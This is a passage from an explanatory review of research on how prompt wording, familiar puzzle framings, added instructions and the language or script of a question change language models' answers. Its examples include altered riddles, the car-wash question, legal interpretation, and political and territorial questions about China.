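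For 64 of the easy puzzles, Malek and colleagues wrote a version with the same logic but an unfamiliar story. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. Every model tested did better with the new story. The models therefore failed on the easy puzzles at least partly because they recognised the originals.

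### The prisoner's dilemma with its labels swapped

A well-known name can have the same effect as a well-known story. Ong (2026) tested this in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two prisoners repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. A popular strategy, tit for tat, is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move.

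Ong swapped the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the rules, so that choosing "defect" had the consequences that "cooperate" normally has. A model that opens with "cooperate" under the standard rules should open with "defect" under the swapped ones. If a model followed the rules and ignored the labels, the rates at which it chose "defect" under the two sets of rules would add up to 100%.

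He described the game in three ways. One prompt named the game, another left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect", and a neutral prompt had players choose between X and Y to avoid losing dollars. The table gives the share of first moves that were "defect" (or Y) under the standard rules and then the swapped ones.

| Model | Game named | Name left out | Neutral wording |
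|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0%, 0% | 0%, 35% | 5%, 100% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0%, 0% | 0%, 70% | 25%, 70% |
| Mistral Nemo, with reasoning | 0%, 0% | 10%, 15% | 11%, 75% |
| Mistral Nemo, without reasoning | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always opened with "cooperate", whatever the rules, and their reasoning referred to tit for tat. Under the neutral wording, each pair of rates added up to between 86% and 105%, close to what following the rules would produce. When only the name was removed, GPT-4o partly adapted to the rules, but Mistral Nemo hardly did.

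The neutral prompt changed several things at once (the labels, the prisoners and the years in prison), so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the models assume the standard game. Each rate comes from only 20 runs. Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen the assumption, because GPT-4o adapted less often with reasoning (35%) than without it (70%) when the name was missing. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 6 to 64 percentage points, and under the neutral wording GPT-4o adapted more often with reasoning. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may make the assumption less often.

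### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

It may be reasonable for a model to give the famous answer. Someone who writes the chameleon puzzle almost exactly, but with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, may have mistyped the number. In that case, a helpful assistant would answer the question the person meant to ask.

This defence is stronger for some changes than for others. It is easy to type "15" for "13" by mistake, or "min" for "max", especially if the function's name still contains "max". But hardly anyone types "five dead people" by accident, or asks only about the goat when they meant to include the wolf and the cabbage. Even when a slip is likely, a good reply would mention the correction, because otherwise a user who meant what they wrote would get a wrong answer without knowing why.

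Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested the defence directly. They collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese, mostly classic puzzles, and changed a key condition in each. One problem asks when two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other will meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction telling the model that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that it should follow their literal meaning. The scores are averages over five runs.

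| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 86% | 25% | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |

Across all the models tested, scores were 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, and still 47 points lower when the models were given the instruction. If the instruction stopped the models from correcting supposed errors, such corrections explain only about a tenth of the drop, or about a fifth for o1.

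But the instruction may not have worked as intended. A question about when two cars will meet presupposes that they will. Telling the model that this question is correct could make it more confident that the cars meet, and so more likely to correct their directions. Of the 158 altered problems, 32 have no solution, and the same conflict could arise in many of those. The altered problems may also be harder than the originals, in which case some of the 52 points are unrelated to recognising a puzzle. Malek and colleagues avoid this second problem by using easy puzzles.

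However, the unfamiliar stories that Malek and colleagues used can't rule out the possibility that models deliberately correct what look like typing errors. A model that did this with famous puzzles would also do better with the story about football fans, because it has no familiar original to restore. The model's written reasoning can be better evidence. When Ong left out the name of the game, GPT-4o correctly wrote that mutual cooperation now led to three years in prison and mutual defection to one, but then wrote that a lone defector goes free, which is true only under the standard rules. A model correcting a supposed mistake would probably have restored all the standard rules or mentioned the problem, so mixing the two versions looks more like a misreading.

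A tester can make the change look deliberate by stating it twice. The chameleon puzzle could specify "15 purple chameleons and the same number of yellow ones", which no single typing error would produce. The tester could also ask the model to list the numbers before it solves the puzzle. If the model wrote "15 purple, 15 yellow" without mentioning a possible mistake, and still concluded that the chameleons could never all be the same colour, it would be hard to argue that it had corrected the user's typing.

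## Telling a model to read a question literally

A user who asks an altered version of a famous puzzle and gets the original puzzle's answer might try again and add "Take the question literally". The model is then supposed to answer the question as worded, without guessing what the user probably meant. Whether that helps depends on how the model went wrong.

Suppose someone asks a model "Which is heavier, a kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers?" and it replies that they weigh the same. That is the right answer to a well-known riddle with one kilogram of each. The model has answered the riddle instead of the question asked, and reading the question literally would correct the mistake.

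A model asked "Do you know when the last train to Shanghai leaves?" might reply "Yes", which may be true but is more literal than anyone would want. An instruction to read questions literally would encourage such replies. Literal reading may also explain some answers to the December questions, since mammoths were alive during many Decembers.

There is little controlled evidence about this exact instruction. Yan and colleagues tried a version that also guaranteed that the problems were correct, and it recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy lost on altered problems. Most of the other evidence comes from related instructions, such as telling a model to look for an implied meaning or to check what a goal requires.

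### Implied meaning

People often convey something without saying it, which linguists call an implicature. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) gives the example of Adrien, who asks Pauline whether Joe brought beer to the party. She answers "He forgot his wallet" and doesn't mention beer, but Adrien understands that the answer is no.

Ruis and colleagues tested models on exchanges of this kind in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022). The model had to decide whether a reply meant yes or no, and in some prompts it was told that the reply had a meaning besides the literal one. According to *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, the task was hard for the models of that time. It was also hard for GPT-4, though GPT-4 did much better than its competitors.

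*Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) tested models on lines from a Chinese sitcom. Each line had four interpretations: the implied meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers. GPT-4 chose the implied meaning 94% of the time, about as often as people did. One other model reached 78.5%, and the rest got between 20% and 60%, where guessing would give 25%. Each new generation of GPT models chose the literal meaning less often. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) similarly reports that some leading models come close to human level on selected tests, while smaller ones often choose the literal meaning.

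Early chatbots could also interpret sentences non-literally. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally means that the mother gave the daughter to the candle. ChatGPT interpreted implausible sentences non-literally 74% of the time, and 92% of the time when they had this structure, in which the writer may have left out "to". People do this too, but this habit would lead a model to treat the change in an altered puzzle as a mistake.

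A model may understand implied meaning better if the prompt explains how it works. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports this result for prompts that summarise a theory of how listeners work out what a speaker means. Such a prompt, or a list of possible interpretations, signals that there is an implied meaning to find, which an ordinary question usually doesn't.

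### The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin posted a question he had put to the chat assistants Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. He wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four answers were to walk. The car has to be at the car wash, so the sensible answer is to drive. The post spread to the technology forum Hacker News, where it got 943 comments.

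Four days later, the software company Opper published a larger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model received the question without a system prompt and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. In a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose "walk". Opper then ran every model ten more times.

| Correct answers in 10 runs | Models |
|---|---|
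| 10 | Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro EU, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B |
| 0 | 33 others, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all Llama and Mistral models |

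Ten runs are enough to separate the top of this table from the bottom, but not to rank adjacent rows. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 35% chance of scoring zero in ten runs, so the zero in the bottom row doesn't show that the model is never right.

The reasoning shows that a model can choose correctly without understanding the problem. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in the single run, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but chose "walk" each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the car wash but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash, although the car would still be at home.

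Opper also had a survey company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". In the table, seven models did better than that and 46 did worse, though Wunderlich says 48 did worse. GPT-5's seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, so it could be better or worse than the average participant.

Over a quarter of participants chose "walk", but they could have done so while knowing that a car wash requires a car. Some probably tapped a button without reading carefully. Random tapping is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because 57% of participants would have had to do it even if everyone else chose "drive". Others may have expected the question to have a point. A cooperative listener might assume that nobody would ask whether to take the car to a car wash, and so imagine that the car is already there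 or that the person only wants to book an appointment. Looking for an intended meaning in this way would lead them to choose "walk".

An instruction to read literally therefore has no obvious effect here. It might discourage a model from assuming that the car is already there. But the question doesn't state where the car is or that it has to be moved, so a model could read it literally without inferring either.

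The question is also less useful now that it is famous, because a model that recognises it can answer correctly without working out anything about cars. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll of 50 models, 36 of 49 votes were still for walking. But in another undated poll by Opper, Sonar Pro answered correctly and mentioned the "AI car wash test" and the usual reasons models fail it.

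### Distance against purpose

The wrong answers usually mention the short distance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance matters by changing it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps. They used seven open models and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For each distance $d$ they calculated

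$$s(d) = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. A model that understood that the car has to come along would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. The table shows the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 km | 200 m |
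| Qwen3 14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3 32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None, even at 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 500 m | 10 m |

The purpose of the trip clearly had an effect, because every model switched to driving sooner for the car wash. But for six of the seven it was only one consideration to weigh against the distance. Qwen3 32B would still favour walking to a car wash a kilometre away. The two curves had nearly the same shape for every model, so that

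$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a roughly constant negative number. GPT-OSS 120B favoured driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It got the car wash right because it only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

These results don't fit a simple version of either account. A model that ignored the purpose would have identical curves, and one that derived the answer from the purpose would have a flat curve for the car wash. The researchers also made each model choose immediately, without writing out any reasoning. That may be why GPT-OSS 120B did well here but got nine out of ten wrong in Opper's test, which also used a different distance and wording.

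### Added facts and added steps

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested what would correct Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the car wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7.

| Added to the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role (an expert advisor) | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user | 6 |
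| The role and four steps | 17 |
| The role, the steps and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

The facts included the model of the user's car and that it was parked in her driveway. The four steps came from a method for answering interview questions: describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. None of them mentions the car, yet they helped much more than the facts did. (The differences between 17, 19 and 20 are small enough to be chance.)

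Jo attributes the improvement to the second step, which makes the model state the task before recommending anything. In all 17 correct answers, the stated task was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was about getting the person there. The model had the necessary knowledge. When Jo replied to the wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 runs that had used the bare question. But this reply reveals the problem, so "Are you sure?" would have been a stricter test.

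The same steps worked much less well inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers out of 100 with the short prompt. Jo then put the steps into an interview coaching product's prompt, which was over 60 lines long. The model got 0 out of 20 right with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

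The longer prompt also told the model to "Lead with specifics", which may have made it answer before it reasoned. In one run it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. That example fits the explanation, but the longer prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo didn't remove that instruction to see whether the answers improved. The follow-up also had no run of the bare question on Sonnet 4.6, so it's unclear how much the newer model needed the steps.

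Neither of Jo's studies tested worked examples. A solved example about posting a heavy parcel might lead a model to account for what has to be moved, or it might only make the model more likely to answer "drive" to these questions. A test containing only car wash questions couldn't distinguish between these effects.

### The cost of looking for a catch

Adding questions without a catch reveals such a habit. If someone only wants to buy a gift card at a car wash 50 metres away, the sensible answer is to walk. A model that always says "drive" would get the original question right and this one wrong.

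Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios on this principle. In one version, an unstated condition rules out the tempting choice. In the other, a small edit removes the condition, as when a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Human raters had to prefer opposite actions in the two versions, or the pair was dropped. Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The researchers measured a model's selectivity as

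$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

where $p_A$ is how often it chose the cautious action (such as driving) when the condition applied, and $p_R$ is how often it chose the same action when the condition was absent. Selectivity is 1 for a model that always adapts and 0 for one that always gives the cautious answer.

| Model | Condition applies | Condition absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
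| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models were more likely to act on a condition that wasn't there than to miss one that was, except in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. In those scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose the right action only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose correctly. The human figures are somewhat too good because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

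The researchers then added an instruction before each question and repeated the test with four models. Three of the instructions told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of these instructions and models improved selectivity by more than chance would explain, and that gain was small (0.04, for DeepSeek R1).

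Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 choose the cautious action 5 points more often when there was no reason to, while its answers to the questions with a condition barely changed. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action in about 43% of the scenarios without a condition, up from 12%, and did no better on the scenarios with one. Testing the prompt only on trick questions would not have revealed this harm.

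This seems to contradict Jo's improvement from 0 to 17 out of 20. The difference may be partly because Li and colleagues required the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model without hidden reasoning had to choose before it wrote out any steps. In an earlier test with free-form answers, listing the conditions helped GPT-5.4. The share of questions it got right in all ten runs rose from 72% to 82% when a condition applied and from 59% to 71% when it didn't. But for Llama 4 Scout, the same instruction lowered the share from 67% to 57% when a condition applied. So the effect depends on the model and the form of the answer, though a model also judged the free-form answers.

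That kind of judge can itself be misled into rejecting correct answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It made no mistakes when its instructions described only the question and the correct answer. When they also mentioned the hidden condition from the other version of the scenario, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the questions without a condition. A false lead about the particular question is more misleading than a general warning about trick questions, but the result shows how strongly a model can follow a hint that doesn't apply.

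A general warning can help when there really is a trick. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include numbers that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5%, and MiniMax M2.7 8.8%. The researchers rewrote and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

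Wu and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on two of the models: a warning that the request might contain an impossible premise, an instruction to give an explicit verdict on whether the request was possible, and an instruction to check this first by any method. All three raised the success rate substantially. The open-ended check helped most and the explicit verdict helped least, perhaps because the models wrote a quick verdict and then did not use it.

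GLM-5.1 recognised the trap but still went along with the request in 44% of its answers, and avoided the trap in 27%. All the requests in the collection are traps, so the results don't measure how often the same warnings would make a model object to a sensible request. Anyone who wants to add "this may be a trick question" to every prompt would need to know that rate first.

### "Ordinary meaning" in court

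American judges often have to decide what a word in a law or contract would mean to ordinary speakers. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means, and later did the same with "physically restrained" in another case. He argued that models can predict how people ordinarily use words because they learn from so much text, from dissertations to comment threads.

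Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Prompting from the bench* with 138 insurance scenarios. In one, a policy covers accessories while they are in the car, and an accident damages a GPS device. Every prompt asked the model to consider only how the key word "would be understood by ordinary speakers of English". This resembles an instruction to read literally, except that the standard is how other people would understand the word.

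The researchers asked 15 models, including GPT-4 and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, about each scenario in nine formats. For each model and scenario, they found the judgement (covered or not covered) that most of the formats produced. The table shows how often each format produced the opposite judgement, calculated from the researchers' counts over all 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

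| Question about John's insurance | Opposite judgement |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Option A: not covered. Option B: covered. | 24% |
| Option A: covered. Option B: not covered. | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
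| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations gave the same judgement in all nine formats. For the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the share of scenarios judged as covered shifted by 44 and 46 percentage points when the question changed from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered". A lawyer could exploit this by trying different wordings until the model's judgement favoured the client.

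Much of the instability comes from negation and the word "disagree", which make it hard to keep track of what "yes" means. A model that tends to say "yes" would give opposite judgements in different formats even if it understood "landscaping" the same way each time. Some of these questions confuse people too. The total also makes GPT-4 look far less steady than it was, since at least seven of the nine formats agreed in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But the order of two options, which doesn't involve negation, also affected the answers.

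Hua and colleagues' scoring objection could apply here, because the researchers used the probabilities of the first word of the answer. To check, they read all 1,242 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found only 14 that might not fit the required format, far too few to explain the reversals.

The scenarios came from an earlier study in which over 1,300 people judged whether losses were covered, with about 30 people per scenario. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who said yes. GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question matched best, accounting for 60% of the variation in that share between scenarios ($R^2 = 0.60$). With a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority opinion 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

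Some of the remaining disagreements were large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. The question was about the words "internal source", which fit a bathtub, but most people presumably noticed that paint isn't water.

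Most of the models in the study are small or old, and the researchers chose them to test whether learning from a lot of text is enough, as Newsom's argument assumes. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the question but still didn't match human judgements well. A judge who reworded the question to check such a model would keep getting the same answer, and could easily mistake that for evidence of what ordinary people think.

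## Wording in questions about countries and territory

A phrase can influence an answer because of the company it usually keeps. If people who believe that embassies are foreign territory use the word "soil" more than other writers do, a question containing "soil" will resemble their texts, and a model may give their answer. Let $w$ be the wording of a question, $a$ an answer and $T$ a body of text the model learned from. Then

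$$p(a \mid w) = \sum_T p(T \mid w)\,p(a \mid T),$$

where $p(T \mid w)$ is how strongly the wording points to that body of text and $p(a \mid T)$ is how common the answer is there. No model works through a list of sources like this, but the formula makes clear what the effect needs. The wording has to be more typical of one body of text than of another, and the two have to give different answers.

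The closest systematic evidence comes from studies that ask the same question in two languages or scripts, since Chinese and English texts often disagree about China. These studies change far more than one phrase. A translated question shares almost no tokens with the original, its words may differ slightly in meaning, and it gives the model a clue about who is asking. A large difference between English and Chinese answers therefore doesn't mean that swapping one English phrase for another would noticeably change the answer.

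### One language in two scripts

The cleanest comparison changes the script of a question but not its language. People in mainland China mostly write Chinese in simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. The Chinese government censors online text much more heavily on the mainland, so simplified text is more likely to reflect its views. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) asked the same questions in both scripts. In the Chinese for "Tell me about Hong Kong", only three of the nine characters differ, and the grammar and meaning are identical.

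One study tested seven models between November 2024 and January 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, and Llama 3.2. Every prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a subject, and each model answered each prompt ten times. Over 1,100 subjects were sensitive in China, such as banned keywords and the names of political prisoners. Another 491 were ordinary nouns, used as a control.

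In one example about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT's answer in simplified characters described their farming, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. Its answer in traditional characters described camps, surveillance and genocide. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the effect, so it can't show how large the typical difference was. They used four measures to assess that, which the table summarises for questions asked in Chinese.

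| Difference between the scripts | Models with it on sensitive subjects | Of these, models without it on ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals | 6 | 5 |
| More opinionated answers in traditional characters | 4 | 2 |
| More answers resembling censored text in simplified characters | 4 | 3 |
| Closer association with positive and negative adjectives in traditional characters | 3 | 1 |

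Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, but the results vary a lot between measures. They counted a difference in refusals in either direction as evidence of bias, and five of the models refused more often in traditional characters, which censored training text wouldn't obviously explain. The third row depends on a classifier trained to distinguish Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia. It classified 91% of a separate set of news articles correctly. For the two Claude models, it labelled many of the answers in traditional characters as censored and almost none of those in simplified characters, the reverse of what the researchers expected.

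The best evidence comes from GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. Their answers resembled censored text more often in simplified characters than in traditional ones when the subject was sensitive, but not when it was an ordinary noun. Changing the script without changing the meaning can therefore affect what a model writes about China. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure why, since they don't know what the models were trained on and people in different regions also write about different things.

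Like the prompt, the characters a model has already written can influence the rest of its answer. When the researchers asked in English for an answer in one script or the other, the differences usually shrank but didn't disappear.

### From state media to answers in Chinese

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a possible route from Chinese state media to chatbots. In CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, about 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the phrasing had spread well beyond its original publishers.

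The researchers then asked commercial models open-ended questions about political leaders, institutions and systems in English and in Chinese. They translated each pair of answers into a single language before comparing them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, as expected from guessing.

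A language model judged answers from four models to a larger set of questions.

| Model | Pairs in which the Chinese question got the answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

These percentages measure how often the answers differed in one direction, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a complete reversal. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also judged their own answers. But the human and automatic figures for GPT-3.5 are close, so the effect probably doesn't come from the automatic judging.

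Many differences between English and Chinese could produce such a gap, so Waight and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the training text. They further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction.

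For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text answered yes in Chinese. The copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The copies differed only in their additional training, so this experiment supports a causal explanation. It also links the effect to the written form of the text, in addition to its content. Training on scripted Chinese news changed answers in other languages too, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and less strongly in English. However, training a model on thousands of similar articles at the end is different from scattering them through trillions of words, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of this text the commercial models were trained on.

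The difference between languages has persisted across several generations of models. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, repeats the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. A panel of six models judged the answers. The audit left out questions that a model refused in either language, because a refusal usually loses to a real answer regardless of what that answer says. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions.

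DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap, with the Chinese question getting the more favourable answer in 59% of pairs. The gap was small because the model's English answers already described the Chinese political system in the government's own terms, which left little room for the Chinese answers to be more favourable. A tester who measured only the effect of wording would have rated this model among the least biased, even though its answers weren't neutral.

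### Questions that name no country

The language of a question can also determine which country's rules a model uses in its answer. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short questions that named no country. They covered taxes, labour rights, public services and similar matters, and one was "unemployment insurance and its coverage". Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat, answered each question in English and in Chinese under three system prompts, giving 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each response was based on. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the annotator on 125.

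The table combines all seven models. The remaining responses compared several countries, stayed general, assumed the rules of some other country or didn't answer.

| System prompt | Language of the question | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24% | 4% |
| None | Chinese | 1% | 51% |
| "Give only one answer" | English | 75% | 1% |
| "Give only one answer" | Chinese | 2% | 53% |

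With no system prompt, the models usually avoided choosing a country when the question was in English. When told to give one answer, they did choose, mostly the United States. The three models from Chinese developers chose it even more often than the American models, assuming American rules in 81% of their answers to English questions. A one-word limit may have had a similar effect on GPT-4.1, discouraging it from asking which December a user meant.

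Guessing China is often sensible because most people who write in Chinese live there, and a human adviser who couldn't ask which country the user meant would probably make the same guess. Guessing a country is riskier in English, which people use in many countries, and guessing China would be wrong for a Chinese speaker who has lost a job in Germany. A model that guesses wrong has mistaken what the user intended, but it could have understood every word of the question. Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone caused the difference, because the translations may not match perfectly and companies may add hidden instructions for users in different languages.

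### Disputed territory

A language model's answer about who owns a disputed territory can change with the language of the question, and with the instructions even when the language stays the same. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested this with BorderLines, a dataset of territorial disputes with questions in the claimants' languages. GPT-4 answered that Crimea belonged to Russia when asked in Russian, and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. Both answers added that the annexation was illegal or lacked international recognition. When the prompt told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it chose Ukraine in both languages. When the prompt had it reason about the population, it reversed its original answers, choosing Ukraine in Russian and Russia in Ukrainian.

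A follow-up, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), asked GPT-4o about the Spratly Islands. The model assigned them to Vietnam in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, but to China in Chinese, whether simplified or traditional. When the researchers supplied documents and asked for direct citations, the English answer changed from Vietnam to China in one of their set-ups. One group of islands is limited evidence, but GPT-4o's answers about this one were evidently not stable.

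Newer models show the same tendency on China's claims in the South China Sea. A version of *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) that covers models from 2026 scores how strongly models agree with political statements. Each statement also appears in an opposing form, so that any general bias toward agreement cancels out. Scores run from −2 to 2, with lower scores closer to China's position.

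| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.20 | −1.79 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | −0.38 | −2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.73 | −1.91 |

In *Same question, different history* (2026), eleven models gave 75,896 answers about disputed national claims. All eleven scored lower in Chinese, though scores like these can make the difference look larger than it would to someone reading a full answer. Only 4.6% of the answers presented one claimant's view as settled fact. The language of the question mostly changed which claim the model put forward, while the model still acknowledged the others.

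A model that is cautious when asked directly about a territorial dispute may be less cautious when asked other questions about the territory. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) reports that an early ChatGPT called the question of who has rights over the West Bank "complex and controversial". Its answers to general questions about the territory revealed more of a position, for instance by describing Israeli control as occupation. Developers may have trained the model to recognise the direct question as a trap.

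The most specific test on Taiwan is the benchmark by Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature. In February 2026 he gave 17 models ten prompts in English and in traditional Chinese. A response passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, didn't evade the question and avoided phrases such as "province of China". The score therefore measures agreement with one side of the dispute as well as factual accuracy. Ko marked the responses himself, and a second reviewer checked the ambiguous ones.

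The abstract reports measurable language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but the results table shows different scores in the two languages for only eight. Six of those did worse in Chinese and two did better. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, each passed 8 prompts in Chinese and all 10 in English. No model's difference was statistically significant. The reported gaps amount to only one or two answers out of 10, a difference that sampling variation could easily produce.

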